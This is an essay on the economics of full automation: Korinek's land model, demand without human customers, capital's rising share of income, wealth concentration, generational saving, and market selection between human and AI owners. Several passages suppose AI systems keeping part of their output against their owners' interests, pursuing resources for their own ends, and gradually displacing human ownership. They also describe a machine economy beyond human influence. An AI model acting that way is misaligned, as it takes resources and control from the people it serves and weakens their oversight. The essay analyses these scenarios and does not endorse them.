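|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1.33 | 0.67 | 0.25 | 4.27 | 0.06 |
| Half | 0.93 | 2.18 | 0.16 | 3.15 | 0.04 |
| A tenth | 0.22 | 3.61 | 0.13 | 0.79 | 0.03 |
| None | 0 | 4.00 | 0.13 | 0 | 0.03 |

If humans have half the land and a machine does the work of four people, the human population is 0.93, slightly below its level of 1 before there were any machines. Humans would need five ninths of the land to keep their population at 1. Once a machine does the work of sixteen people, half the land supports a population of 3.15. Wages fall almost to nothing in every row of the table, but the human population depends mainly on how much land humans have.

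Owning the land protects people even against machines that are moderately better than they are. If humans own all of it and Am is 1.5, a machine would earn 0.75 but need 1, so machines can't establish themselves. If the same humans lived on wages alone, the machines would displace them. Korinek's general condition is that machines benefit landowning humans only if (1 − a) × Am/sm is greater than Ah/sh. In the example, a machine must do the work of at least two people. Below that level, humans and machines compete for resources, so more of one means fewer of the other, while above it the first machines allow the human population to grow.

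The legal status of machines matters surprisingly little here. At the human maximum, machines use up exactly what they earn, and humans receive all the rent. Korinek notes that this could describe a society where humans own the machines or one where the machines are "emancipated but broke". A machine that owns itself but has no land spends its whole wage on electricity and repairs, so it uses no more of the economy's resources than a machine that somebody owns.

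The economy moves away from the human maximum if machines receive more than their upkeep. Korinek mentions that sufficiently intelligent machines might keep some of what they produce, much as managers sometimes do at shareholders' expense. They might also start out with property, or save more of their income than people do.

Korinek (2019), in *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents (AIAs)*, tries to measure how much output machines already absorb. In the second quarter of 2018, household consumption was 68% of American GDP, investment 18% and government spending 17% (the total exceeds 100% because of imports). He classes investment as machine absorption, and thinks the true figure is much higher because firms count much of their technology spending as a running cost. But investment also includes houses and roads, and nearly all of it served human customers, so it is a poor measure of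 how far machines already compete with people for resources.

### Would human numbers fall to zero?

Korinek's most pessimistic result concerns the general model, with many goods and any production function. If machines keep getting more productive, he states, the human wage and the human population both go to zero unless at least one of these conditions holds:

- Humans stay at the human maximum, so AI systems have no property rights of their own.
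- AI systems have no use for any of the fixed factors that go into the goods humans consume.
- Human labour is essential for making something that AI systems can't do without.

The last condition can't hold under full automation, because machines can then by definition make everything they need. People's taste for human priests or nannies wouldn't satisfy it either, unless AI systems shared that taste and couldn't do without those services. The condition about fixed factors is more plausible for some resources than others. People have little use for the silicon in chips, and AI systems have no use for the fertility of soil. But a field can hold either wheat or solar panels, and both people and AI systems need energy.

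Korinek's proposition looks too strong when humans own land. In the table's row where they own half of it, none of the three conditions holds: humans are not at their maximum, machines compete for the land, and nothing requires human labour. The wage falls towards zero as machines improve, as the proposition predicts, and it does so even when humans own everything. Yet the human population grows from 0.93 to 3.15, and would keep growing, because better machines raise the rent on the human half of the land. Korinek's slides don't prove the proposition, so it isn't clear which further assumption would rule this case out.

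There is a more general reason to doubt that humans would die out while they kept their land. If they owned half of every fixed factor they need, they could stop trading with machines and farm their half with the old technology. Half the land with half the workers yields half the output, so it would support at least half the original population. They would trade with machines only if that left them better off, as in the example, where trade raises the human population from 0.5 to 0.93. The argument works for any share, however productive machines become.

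The floor is only as secure as the land it depends on. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a research agenda on risks to human survival, warns that a machine economy powerful enough to reshape the planet would by default be hazardous to people through its use of resources, its waste or both. A family that owned its farm outright could still lose its harvest to a neighbour's heat and fumes. The floor also applies to humans as a group, so a person with no land is in the bottom row of the table, whatever other people own.

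In this one-good economy, then, the human population goes to zero only if humans lose their share of the land faster than machines raise its value. If the human share falls by four fifths, from a half to a tenth, while Am rises from 4 to 16, the human population falls only from 0.93 to 0.79. Korinek's proposition may well be right if AI owners keep buying land, or take it, until people have none. But that outcome depends on saving and property rights, and doesn't follow from machine productivity alone.

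People's share of output can still become small. If they own half the land and rent is half of output, their share falls towards a quarter as machines improve. If rent were only 5% of output, the same land would bring them 2.5% of output. People would then be marginalised relative to the whole economy but not in absolute terms, and they might suffer no hardship.

The model also assumes that every gain leads to more people, which no longer happens in rich countries. Korinek's 2019 slides include a more realistic rule, under which the human population grows at its own pace as long as income covers upkeep, and shrinks only when it doesn't. If humans owned half the land, machines did the work of sixteen people and the human population stayed at 1, each person would receive about three times upkeep, almost 99% of it from rent. The same land could instead support three times as many people with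 just enough to cover upkeep.

### How the race could unfold

Korinek and Stiglitz describe in words how an economy might reach such a steady state, and admit that following them takes "a certain suspension of disbelief". They assume that humans don't or can't claim ownership of highly intelligent AI systems, which then operate on their own behalf.

At first, humanity as a whole gains from trading with AI systems, because they are still few, their output is cheap, and much of what they need is of little interest to people. People who own something the AI systems need, such as programming skills or intellectual property, gain the most. Workers without useful skills already lose income, but to most observers this stage would look like an ordinary productivity boom.

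As AI systems multiply, they compete with people for land and energy, and prices rise. People who depend on wages face these higher prices while their pay is falling. In the lecture published as *The Economics of Transformative AI*, Korinek says there are many reasons to expect wages to fall faster than energy prices. Food takes a lot of energy to produce, so workers could find it harder to afford even if its dollar price fell.

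*Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (Song, 2026) shows that rising land prices are not inevitable. In the model, people divide their resources between an automated good, a good in fixed supply such as land, and everything else. Automation raises the rent on land only if it reduces total spending on the automated good. Suppose people have 100 units of resources, spend 40 on automated goods, and value land and everything else equally. The rent on land is then 60. If the price of automated goods halves and people buy one and a half times as many, they spend 30, and the rent rises to 70. If they buy three times as many, they spend 60, and the rent falls to 40.

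This is a useful correction for the early stage, when humans are still the main customers and cheap AI services might lead them to buy far more of those services. It is of little use later, because Song's model assumes that making the automated good requires no land and that the number of buyers never changes. In Korinek's model, machines multiply and each new one adds to the demand for land, so rent grows in step with output.

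Neither model includes dates, but we can make a rough calculation for energy. Korinek and Stiglitz estimate that humanity uses about 0.1% of the energy that Earth receives from the sun, at least five times Trammell and Korinek's figure. If energy use grew by 18% a year, as output does in Korinek and Suh's fully automated economy, it would equal the whole supply in about 42 years on the higher estimate and 51 on the lower one. Good sites, power lines and building permits would run short much sooner. Energy from beyond Earth could postpone the limit. Korinek isn't sure whether the next bottleneck will be energy, rare minerals or something else.

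The example with a = 1/2 makes land run short unrealistically early. At the other extreme, with a = 0.05, near today's share of income for natural resources, effective labour could grow by a factor of almost 400 billion before the wages of machines with Am = 4 fell to their upkeep. No planet could support that much labour, so the share of income going to land and energy would have to rise before then. Until it did, people could live through a long period in which machines were everywhere and natural resources still seemed plentiful.

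Korinek and Stiglitz don't expect the human population to decline through famine, as Malthus would have predicted. People in rich countries choose how many children to have, and they want to give each child enough space, a good education and decent prospects. If these become too expensive, many couples will have one child or none, and the population will shrink without anyone starving. (The two economists also mention stranger ways to economise, such as drugs that reduce how much energy the body needs.)

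In the model, this amounts to a higher human upkeep cost. With half the land and Am = 4, doubling the upkeep that parents consider acceptable reduces the human population from 0.93 to 0.41. Such a decline would be hard to recognise as the result of competition with machines, because birth rates can fall for many other reasons and each couple would see its decision as a private one about money and space. The decline would be reversible as long as people kept enough land. Korinek and Stiglitz worry that people won't, since AI owners may be more patient and able to pay more, and suggest reserving some land and energy for humans.

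### Whether the economy needs human customers

A popular objection is that displacement could never go so far, because machines don't buy anything. If people had no wages, companies would have no customers and so no reason to keep their factories running.

Korinek calls this a fallacy. At the machine maximum in the example, 4 machines produce 4 units of output and use all 4 as upkeep, so nothing goes unsold. In practice, a power company might sell electricity to a data centre, which sells designs to a robot factory, which sells repair robots to the power company. Each business has paying customers, none of them human. In his lecture, Korinek describes this as an economy "of the machines, by the machines, and for the machines", and adds that he doesn't think people want it.

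Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, model a growing economy of this kind, in which a single AI entity owns all the capital, spends a constant fraction of output on its own goals and reinvests the rest. Humans consume only what the government collects by taxing the entity. Without the tax, human consumption is zero and the economy grows faster, because the entity has more to reinvest. The model shows that such an economy is internally consistent, but not that it is likely, since Korinek and Lockwood assume that the entity owns all the capital. They suggest that this could happen if AI systems pursued resources for their own ends. The outcome would be very similar if a few human owners already had all they wanted to consume and reinvested the rest.

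A better version of the objection concerns the period when humans still own the machines. Alex Imas's *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?* describes an island where 100 workers and 10 owners live on fish and coconuts. Each owner wants only ten of each per day. Once machines do all the fishing and harvesting, the workers have no income. The machines could produce 10,000 units a day, but the owners want only 200, so most of the machines stand idle and the island produces less than it did before automation.

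Imas then works through a numerical example for a whole economy. Workers initially receive 60% of income and spend 90 cents of each extra dollar, while owners spend 20 cents. On average, people therefore spend 62 cents of an extra dollar. With 38 units of spending that doesn't depend on income, output is 38/(1 − 0.62) = 100. After automation, workers receive only 5% of income, so people spend an average of only 23.5 cents of an extra dollar. Lower prices raise the spending that doesn't depend on income, but only to 40, because people have most of what they want. Output falls to 40/(1 − 0.235), or about 52.

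This calculation leaves out the income that owners don't spend. They could invest it, and building a data centre creates demand just as buying dinner does. Imas estimates that investment would have to rise from 15% to more than half of output to keep output at 100. That seems implausible if the only reason to invest is to sell more goods to people who already have all they want. If interest rates can't fall far enough to encourage that much investment, output drops to about 37. But an owner who wants more machines for their own sake would normally invest most of their income. Korinek and Lockwood's AI entity does this, and its economy never runs short of demand.

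Imas concludes that AI probably won't shrink the economy, because that would require labour's share of income to collapse almost completely, owners to run out of new things to want, and governments to do nothing about it. Imas still expects weak demand to keep growth below many forecasts.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, explain why companies might cause such a slump even if they could all see it coming. A firm that replaces a worker keeps the whole saving in wages. The worker then spends less, but every firm in the market shares the lost sales. If there are 100 equal firms, the one that automates bears 1% of the loss. Each firm therefore automates more than would be best for all of them, and both workers and owners end up worse off.

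How much companies over-automate depends on the figures assumed. Suppose AI costs 30% of the wage, workers spend half their income on the industry's products, and other work or benefits replace 30% of the income they lose. In a market with very many firms, companies would then automate twice as many tasks as would maximise their combined profits. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledge that AI has not yet displaced enough workers for the effect to show up clearly in profits.

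The basic model assumes that owners spend none of their profits in the industry. If they do spend some there, demand recovers. With the same numbers and no cost of adapting tasks to AI, automation stops reducing total spending once owners spend at least half their profits on the industry's products. If each further task is harder to adapt, owners' spending reduces the excess automation but doesn't eliminate it. Machines that spent everything they earned on upkeep and copies of themselves would spend a larger share of their income than workers or owners, but they would buy different things.

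The demand argument is therefore a good reason to expect trouble while human owners collect most of the income and don't know what to do with it, but a weak reason to think that people are safe. A slump caused by missing wages would make people poorer sooner, and companies could escape it by selling to other machines. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* similarly argues that once machines can sustain and expand an economy without people, humanity can no longer influence them by offering or refusing to trade. This applies to people who have only their work to offer, but someone who owns land or a power station still has something that machines need, and has rent to spend as a customer.

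## Could humans live on what they own?

A person earning the $4,000 wage ceiling would be $13,000 a year short of upkeep. Investments worth $260,000 would cover the gap at a 5% annual return, and $65,000 would be enough at 20%. If property rights hold and humans own all the machines and land, how well people live depends on what those assets earn and which people own them.

### Rich humans and poor machines

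Robin Hanson's model has wages falling with the price of computers, but he is much less pessimistic about people's living standards. After a conversation with Hanson, the economist Bryan Caplan summarised their points of agreement in *What the Future Holds*, published on Econlib. They expect machines to become cheap and nearly perfect replacements for human workers, pushing wages down to subsistence for both. The machines will vastly outnumber people and have only their wages to live on, while people will consume far more than that because they will also own land, capital and huge numbers of robots. Caplan summarises this as "Simon for people, Malthus for robots", after Julian Simon, an economist who argued that people tend to get richer as their numbers grow. He adds that the robots' poverty doesn't matter if they have no experiences.

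"Subsistence" here has to mean the upkeep cost of a machine, which may be too little to feed a person. That would make little difference to an owner. In the land model, if humans owned half the land, each person could receive about three times that upkeep cost.

That figure is an average. Hanson's forecast is also about an average, since he said the few humans who aren't robots might keep a high average living standard. An average can be high while many people have nothing. Caplan's argument works for anyone who owns "much more than their own labor", but he doesn't say how many people would.

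### Why capital's share of income would rise

Owners have been accumulating capital for centuries, yet capital's share of national income in developed countries has mostly stayed between 20% and 40%. Capital's total income is the number of machines multiplied by what each one earns, and each one earns less as machines become more plentiful. If earnings per machine fall faster than the number of machines grows, capital's share of income shrinks, and economists call capital and labour gross complements. If earnings per machine fall more slowly, the share grows, and capital and labour are gross substitutes.

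The table compares two economies, each with one unit of labour and no technical progress. In the first, output is KL/(K + L), where K is capital and L is labour. In the second, it is (√K + √L)², the formula in Trammell's earlier example.

| Units of capital | Complements: capital share | Complements: wage | Substitutes: capital share | Substitutes: wage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.25 | 50% | 2 |
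| 100 | 1% | 0.98 | 91% | 11 |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 1.00 | 99% | 101 |

Wages rise whether machines and workers are complements or substitutes, but the division of income differs. When they are complements, owners who accumulate machines end up competing for scarce workers, who receive nearly all the income, whereas when they are substitutes, nearly all of it goes to the owners.

The economist Thomas Piketty argued in 2013 that capital and labour have long been substitutes, and that inequality therefore tends to grow until a war or other shock interrupts it. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel say they think Piketty was wrong about the past but will probably be right about the future. They cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital does not easily replace labour, at least in the United States. They also point out that inventors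 have mostly tried to save labour, which suggests that labour was the bottleneck.

Extra capital is less useful when there aren't enough workers to use it, just as a third hammer is of little use to somebody with two hands. Once robots can do everything, owners can keep adding them without running short of workers, and the capital share of income rises towards 100%. Trammell and Patel argue that this can happen even if some human jobs remain, as long as customers consider a machine-made alternative to each one a reasonable substitute. If AI still depends on people for some important goods, they expect spending to shift towards those goods, and the labour share could even increase.

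### Robots that build robots

The historical estimates are less reassuring than they seem. *Growth, automation, and the long-run share of labor* (Ray and Mookherjee, 2021) shows that the labour share can fall to zero even if capital and labour are poor substitutes within each industry, and even without technological progress.

The outcome in the model depends on whether robots can replace themselves. In its worked example, making robots takes machinery and work by either humans or robots. However much machinery there is, one unit of work produces at most two robots. If a robot does 40% as much work as a human, it can produce at most 0.8 of a robot. Robots then never pay for themselves, and labour keeps 50% of income forever. If a robot does 60% as much work as a human, it can produce up to 1.2 robots. Robots can then multiply without human help, which limits how high their price can go. As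 long as some households are patient enough to keep saving, machines accumulate, human wages rise until robots are cheaper, and one industry after another automates.

The robot in this example need only be a little more than half as productive as a person. Human wages stop rising once they reach the cost of having robots do the same work. In the general model, wages can grow without limit as long as there is always some occupation in which robots are very poor replacements for the last few humans, and retraining for it stays affordable. Even then, capital income grows faster than wages.

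Ray and Mookherjee also find that the labour share would not vanish if robots could not replicate, if some industry always needed humans, if people could keep improving at the same job without limit, or if people spent a growing share of their income on human-made things as they got richer. The last condition seems the most plausible under full automation, and is close to Hanson's case of services that people want only from other people. Their model also assumes that everything except human labour can be manufactured, so shortages of land or energy never limit the production of robots.

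### How far the labour share would fall

Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, accepts that AI could make capital and labour substitutes and push the capital share up, but he disputes that the share would therefore reach 100%. Savers add machines only while the return covers the value the machines lose plus the savers' impatience, which he puts at 3–5% a year. AI hardware might lose 30% of its value a year, mostly because newer models make it obsolete. For capital's share to reach 100%, the return would then have to stay above roughly 33% however many machines there were. If it dropped below that, accumulation would stop, perhaps with capital's share at 70% or 80%.

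The second economy in the table shows how sensitive the result is. If its output is multiplied by a productivity level A, the return on one more machine falls towards A as machines accumulate, but never below it. If savers require a return h that is higher than A, accumulation stops when capital's share of income equals A/h. With A at 22% and h at 33%, capital ends up with two thirds of income and workers with one third. If machines lost value more slowly and h fell to 20%, accumulation would never stop and the labour share would go to zero.

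Obsolescence is probably less of a constraint than the 33% figure suggests. Last year's chip loses value because this year's does more for the same money, but that improvement also raises the return on new investment. Albrecht recognises both effects and doesn't know which would be stronger.

He describes a second route to a zero labour share, in which machines replace people perfectly. This route also depends on how far machines multiply, because in Korinek and Stiglitz's model, AI workers identical to human workers reduce the human share in the long run only by outnumbering people. He therefore overstates the effect of perfect replacement when he says it makes labour worthless however little capital there is.

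Albrecht notes that a shortage of land would also stop accumulation, but landowners would probably gain more from that than workers would. His reply is most persuasive about the transition, when people may earn wages for decades and can still save some of them.

### A house, some shares or a field

Whether people could live on their assets depends heavily on which assets they own. Trammell and Patel put natural resources at about 5% of world income and see few signs of an increase. As long as machines can multiply freely, most income therefore goes to the owners of companies. But they write that natural resources' share would presumably rise to 100% if we filled the world with solar panels and robot factories. By the earlier estimate for energy, fast growth could bring us to that limit within roughly half a century.

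A 5% share of income for natural resources can still be worth having, because nobody can dilute it by making more land. Suppose total income grows from 100 to 10,000 while natural resources keep their 5%. Rent then grows from 5 to 500, and someone who owns a thousandth of all natural resources receives a hundred times as much rent without saving anything. If someone who owns a thousandth of all machines spends everything she earns, she keeps the same machines while other investors build new ones. Her income doubles if the return on capital doubles. She could outpace the landowner only by reinvesting much of what she earns.

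Averages like these are little help in choosing a piece of land. American firms are building data centres in the Gulf states because of the oil there, whereas pasture in Montana costs about $920 an acre and may stay cheap for a long time.

Once land and energy are scarce and most income goes to rent, a company that owned only robots would pay its shareholders the lowest return that patient investors will accept. A company that also owned mines or power station sites would pay them rent as well. Someone with shares in every company would therefore be partly protected, and better protected the more natural resources those companies owned.

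Most people who own something own a home. Among the poorer half of Americans, real estate makes up about half of all wealth. A house saves its owner from paying rent, which is a large part of the owner's upkeep, but it doesn't produce food or electricity. The typical American house costs $411,000. If the owner could sell it and invest the money at 5%, it would provide about $20,500 a year. But Trammell and Patel doubt that ordinary houses will share in the boom's gains, because they aren't useful to robot factories and the very rich won't want them.

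Most of a house's price comes from the building or from being close to other people, and closeness is worth less if nobody commutes. The same money would buy more than 400 acres of that Montana pasture. At the pasture price, a quarter-acre plot would be worth $230. A shortage of land might eventually make the plot valuable, but the owner would have to move out to collect the money, and then pay just as much for land elsewhere.

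### Who owns what now

The American labour share was 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*. The series began in 1947, and the figure was 63.9% at the start of 2000 (Crosby, *A new low for American workers*, 2026). By a different measure, employees' pay and benefits made up 49.6% of the whole economy's income in the third quarter. That puts 2026 on track to be the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half of income, according to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026).

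These records are weak evidence about AI. A Federal Reserve official, quoted in EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026), dates the start of the decline to 2001, long before AI could do office work. If labour's share kept falling at its average pace since 2000, it would take about another 125 years to reach zero. Full automation would presumably make it fall faster, but the data don't yet show that full automation has begun.

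Wealth is far more unequal than income in the United States. The Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0, where everyone has the same amount, to 1, where one person has everything. Trammell and Patel put it at 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own.

Shares in companies are more concentrated still. The table uses their figures for publicly traded stock in 2023.

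| American households, by wealth | Fraction of all public stock | Average holding, compared with the national average |
|---|---|---|
| Richest 1% | 54% | 54 times |
| Next 9% | 39% | 4.3 times |
| Next 40% | 6% | 0.15 times |
| Poorest half | 1% | 0.02 times |

If all national income were paid out as dividends in these proportions, the average household in the poorest half would get 2% of the average income. The economy would have to grow fiftyfold before that household received what an average household gets today. At 18% a year, that would take about 24 years, and the household would still need to buy food in the meantime. People who start with no shares, as 42% of Americans did in 2022, would get no dividends however much the economy grew.

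The fastest-growing companies may be the hardest to invest in. Private firms, whose shares the public can't trade, held 8% of American corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19% now. Trammell and Patel estimate that if all income went to owners of capital and everyone owned the same mix of assets, the income Gini, a measure of inequality from 0 to 1, would rise to about 0.75. They suggest 0.95 as an illustration of what it could be with a realistic mix. The highest income Gini on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

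The United States is more unequal than other rich countries, but wealth is more concentrated than income in every country where economists have measured both. Differences between countries could matter even more. For about 75 years the poorest countries have grown faster than the richest on average, because imported equipment and methods made their workers much more productive. If machines can operate without workers, poor countries lose that advantage. A country with a tenth as much capital per person as its neighbour would then have about a tenth of the income, and the gap would persist.

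Oil or minerals would help some countries, though foreigners often own them. In South Africa, foreigners own about half. Humanity could therefore own everything and be extremely rich, as Hanson and Caplan expect, while whole countries had little to live on except transfers from abroad.

### Young people who can't save

People who start without assets have usually acquired them by saving part of their wages while young, then lived on the savings in old age. A worker who needs $260,000 and earns 5% a year on investments can reach it by saving about $7,900 a year for twenty years. If only ten years of good wages remain, the worker has to save about $20,700 a year. Somebody who starts work after wages have fallen below the cost of living can't save at all.

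Sachs and Laurence Kotlikoff argued in 2012 that this could make each new generation poorer than the last. Sachs, Benzell and LaGarda give the simplest version in *Robots* (2015). In their model, everyone lives for two periods, working in the first and retired in the second. The young save a fixed fraction of their wages, and retired people spend everything they have, leaving nothing to their children. Savers can buy robots, which produce goods without human help, or machines that people work with. As in Trammell and Korinek's two-sector model, better robots draw investment away from those machines, and wages fall.

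Suppose people save 30% of their wages, equipment receives a third of the income where people work with it, and each unit invested in robots produces two units a generation later. Then robots become twice as good, and each unit produces four. With the original wage set at 100, the model gives these results:

| Generation | Wage | Spending when young | Spending when retired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retires before robots improve | 100 | 70 | 60 |
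| Has already saved when they improve | 100 | 70 | 120 |
| Every later generation | 71 | 49 | 85 |

The second generation gets the old wages and the new returns. Later generations have less to spend when young and more when retired. People in the model care more about their working years, so for these later generations the change is as bad as losing 13% of their spending in both halves of life. Output rises from 160 to 191 when the robots improve, then drops to 156 a generation later, because people with lower wages save less, which leaves less capital of every kind.

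Later generations lose whenever the saving rate is below ε/(1 − ε), where ε is equipment's share of income in the work that people do. If ε is a third, they lose at any saving rate below 50%. The condition is easy to meet, but it comes from a model in which human-made and robot-made goods are identical. When Sachs and colleagues add a second good that robots can't make, people may benefit from higher demand for it, and a large enough improvement in robots can lead to lasting growth.

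*Robots Are Us*, by Benzell, Kotlikoff, LaGarda and Sachs, uses a related model with software in place of robots. As code lasts longer, old programs compete with the people who write new ones. In a simulation that Imas describes, national income first rises by 7.8% and later settles 4.2% below where it started. Wages fall by 25% and the physical capital stock by 65%. With a much higher saving rate, the same improvement in software makes people permanently better off. Imas thinks lasting decline is unlikely, partly because each period in the model lasts 30 to 40 years, which gives governments and pension funds plenty of time to react. Even in the simple model, transferring some capital income from the old to the young makes every generation better off.

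The prediction that the whole economy shrinks depends on wages being the only source of savings, but real owners also reinvest profits and leave bequests. Caballero (2026) argues in *Speculative Growth and the AI “Bubble”* that AI moves income towards capital owners, who save more than workers do, so total saving could rise. Edhan and Hellman (2026) identify in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* a “breakaway” point after which income from machines and AI labour pays for further automation without any savings from workers. Automation can reach that point even while reducing output, if it moves enough income to people who reinvest it.

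Breakaway removes the danger that capital will run out, but it doesn't help a young person who has none. Investors would no longer need her savings, and she would have no wage to save from. Trammell and Patel expect that the wealth of each new generation would then depend almost entirely on how much wealth parents had per child and how much of it they passed on. Two parents with $260,000 each could live on their investments and small wages. If they spent all their income and left the capital equally to four children, each child would inherit $130,000. With a 5% return and a $4,000 wage, each child would have $10,500 a year, well short of the $17,000 each needs.

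## Does the owner who saves most end up with everything?

The parents who left each child half of their property had spent everything they earned. If their neighbours had earned the same income and reinvested most of it, the wealth gap between the two families would have grown every year without anybody cheating. Some people suspect that nothing would naturally stop such a gap from growing, so the owner whose resources grow fastest would eventually hold nearly everything. If they are right, AI systems that owned property and saved more than people do could reduce the human share of wealth to almost nothing, even if everyone honoured contracts and property rights.

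### Ramsey's two classes

Frank Ramsey (1928) proposed this idea in *A Mathematical Theory of Saving*. He imagined families that live for ever and differ in their impatience, the yearly rate at which they discount future enjoyment. A family with an impatience of 5% saves if its investments return more than 5% a year. If they return less, the family runs down its capital, then borrows as much as lenders allow, and its consumption falls towards bare subsistence.

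The return on capital drops as capital accumulates, so it eventually becomes too low for less patient families to keep saving, while more patient families continue. Ramsey concluded that society would settle into two classes, "the thrifty enjoying bliss and the improvident at the subsistence level". By bliss he meant the greatest satisfaction that any income can bring, which he assumed a finite income could provide. His thrifty families therefore stop accumulating at some point, and several of them can share the capital. Without that assumption, only the most patient family ends up owning capital.

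Becker (1980), in *On the Long-Run Steady State in a Simple Dynamic Model of Equilibrium*, assumed that nobody can borrow and proved that there is then only one steady state, in which the most patient household owns all the capital and every other household spends exactly what it earns in wages (Mitra and Sorger, 2013, *On Ramsey's conjecture*). At about the same time, Truman Bewley studied an economy where people can borrow against their future wages. There, all but the most patient households end up consuming nothing, because they have already spent everything they will ever earn.

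Becker's proof describes the steady state but doesn't show that an economy would reach it. Later economists studied models where time advances in separate steps, such as years, and found cases where the economy cycles or behaves chaotically, including one where even the most patient household repeatedly has no capital. Mitra and Sorger proved that in continuous time, which Ramsey had used, the most patient household always owns everything after some finite period. Growth in the number of households can also change the result. *Heterogeneous Patience, Population Growth, and Wealth Accumulation* (Bouché and Pakhnin, 2025) models an economy where new people keep arriving without any assets, and in some of its steady states less patient owners keep part of the capital.

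In Becker's result, the most patient household ends up owning all the capital, but the other households' living standards hold up fairly well because they still earn wages and the patient household's capital makes their work more productive. Full automation could remove that protection. At the $4,000 wage ceiling, people who have run down their savings couldn't live on what they earn, and their position would be closer to the one Bewley described.

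### While wealth can keep growing

Ramsey's outcome depends on the return to capital falling as capital accumulates. The economist Takashi Hayashi contrasts this with a constant return, under which everyone whose impatience is below the return gets richer without limit and everyone more impatient than that falls towards zero or subsistence. A constant return is a reasonable description of an economy where robots can build more robots and land and energy are still plentiful.

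Suppose humans own 99% of all wealth in such an economy and AI owners have the other 1%. Both earn 10% a year on their investments, but humans save half their income and AI owners save 95%. Human wealth then grows by 5% a year and AI wealth by 9.5%. With continuous compounding, AI owners catch up after ln(99)/0.045 ≈ 102 years.

| Years from the start | Human wealth, compared with the start | Human share of all wealth |
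|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 99% |
| 50 | 12 times | 91% |
| 102 | 165 times | 50% |
| 150 | 1,800 times | 10% |
| 200 | 22,000 times | 1.2% |

Human spending grows as fast as human wealth, so the human share of wealth shrinks without humans becoming poorer. How quickly this happens depends heavily on the gap between the saving rates of humans and AI owners. If humans saved 85% of their income, AI owners would need about 460 years to catch up.

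The example also treats humans as a single saver, which makes their prospects look worse than they are. Suppose that 1% of human wealth belonged to people or foundations that saved 95% of their income. Their wealth would start at about the same size as the AI owners' and grow at the same rate, so the human share could never fall below about half. Few people would benefit, though, because nearly all of the human half would eventually belong to these high savers and their heirs.

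### When growth stops

The example can't continue for 200 years on Earth if energy use must grow in proportion to wealth. By the two earlier estimates, energy use can grow a thousandfold or five-thousandfold before it equals the sunlight that reaches the planet. Total wealth in the example grows that much in about 117 or 136 years, when humans would still have 34% or 18% of it.

The return on investment would then fall, because owners would have nowhere to put more machines. In the simplest version of the theory, people spend a fraction of their wealth each year equal to their impatience. Humans who spend half of a 10% return spend 5% of their wealth, and AI owners who save 95% of that return spend 0.5%. If the return dropped to 0.5% and humans went on spending as before, their wealth would shrink by 4.5% a year. They would have become about 900 times richer during the 136 years of growth,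 and would lose that gain in another 150.

Much of this decline would happen through voluntary sales. A field that earns $1,000 a year in rent is worth $20,000 to a person with an impatience of 5% and $200,000 to an AI owner with an impatience of 0.5%, so both gain from a sale at any price in between. The seller can live very well for a while, but their descendants will have neither the field nor the rent. Humans who own land have a secure minimum living standard however productive machines become, but they lose it if they sell.

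Yet people could keep their share much more easily at this stage than during growth. While the economy was growing, they would have had to reinvest 95% of their income to keep up with the AI owners. Once growth has stopped, they only need to live within their income and not sell. A family that spent all $1,000 of its rent income every year would still own the field after a thousand years.

Ramsey's conclusion therefore relies on impatience being a fixed trait that people act on even as it ruins them. That seems doubtful for people who have become hundreds of times richer. Trammell and Patel note that saving rises with income all the way up the income distribution, so part of the gap between human and AI saving might close as people get richer, though a single extravagant generation would be enough to sell the land.

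### The Kelly rule

How fast an owner's wealth grows depends on how much risk they take as well as how much they save. The investor with the highest average return often does not end up richest.

Suppose investors can repeatedly make a bet that doubles the stake 60% of the time and loses it 40% of the time. The table shows what happens to investors who each stake a different fixed fraction of their wealth every round.

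| Fraction of wealth staked | Growth of average wealth per round | Growth of typical wealth per round |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1% | 0.9% |
| 20% | 4% | 2.0% |
| 50% | 10% | −3.3% |
| 100% | 20% | Almost certain ruin |

Investors who stake everything each round have the highest average wealth, because the few who win every time become extremely rich. After ten rounds, the other 99.4% have nothing. The Kelly rule, which dates from 1956, is to stake the fraction that maximises the expected growth rate of wealth, which is 20% in this game. Over enough rounds, an investor who follows it will almost certainly overtake one who consistently stakes any other fraction.

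Robin Hanson's blog post *Dreamtime Finance* describes the Kelly rule as close to the plan that would win an evolutionary competition among investors. The ideal plan would also account for likely price movements. In a stock market, the corresponding rule is to divide money among assets in proportion to each one's expected share of all dividends. If everyone else invests by some different fixed rule, a newcomer who follows this one can start with almost nothing and gain a growing share of the market.

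### Which owners a market favours

Economists call the general idea market selection. It began as a defence of the assumption that companies maximise profits. Armen Alchian and Milton Friedman argued in the early 1950s that managers needn't calculate anything correctly, because companies that happened to behave profitably would grow and the others would disappear. *Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley, 2007) reviews the results of applying this argument to investors.

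In the clearest case, one trader saves at least as large a fraction of wealth as anyone else and spreads investments across possible outcomes according to their true probabilities. This trader eventually owns everything, and prices end up as if no one else were in the market. Accurate beliefs matter because people sell their claims on outcomes they consider impossible, and if one of those outcomes occurs, the buyers collect the proceeds.

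Patience can make up for poor forecasts. In the standard model, if traders bet once a year on a coin that lands heads 60% of the time, believing the coin is fair slows the growth of a trader's wealth as much as two extra percentage points of impatience would. AI owners could therefore gain on humans by forecasting better, even if they saved no more. Trammell and Patel expect this advantage to disappear once everybody can buy the same AI investment advice, although richer investors could afford more of it.

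Their own list of who would inherit the earth has four parts. They expect nearly everything to go to people who:

- start out richest, because some of the best investments are open only to large private investors;
- are most patient, or save as if they were;
- invest in the way closest to the Kelly rule;
- can commit themselves and their heirs to carrying on in the same way.

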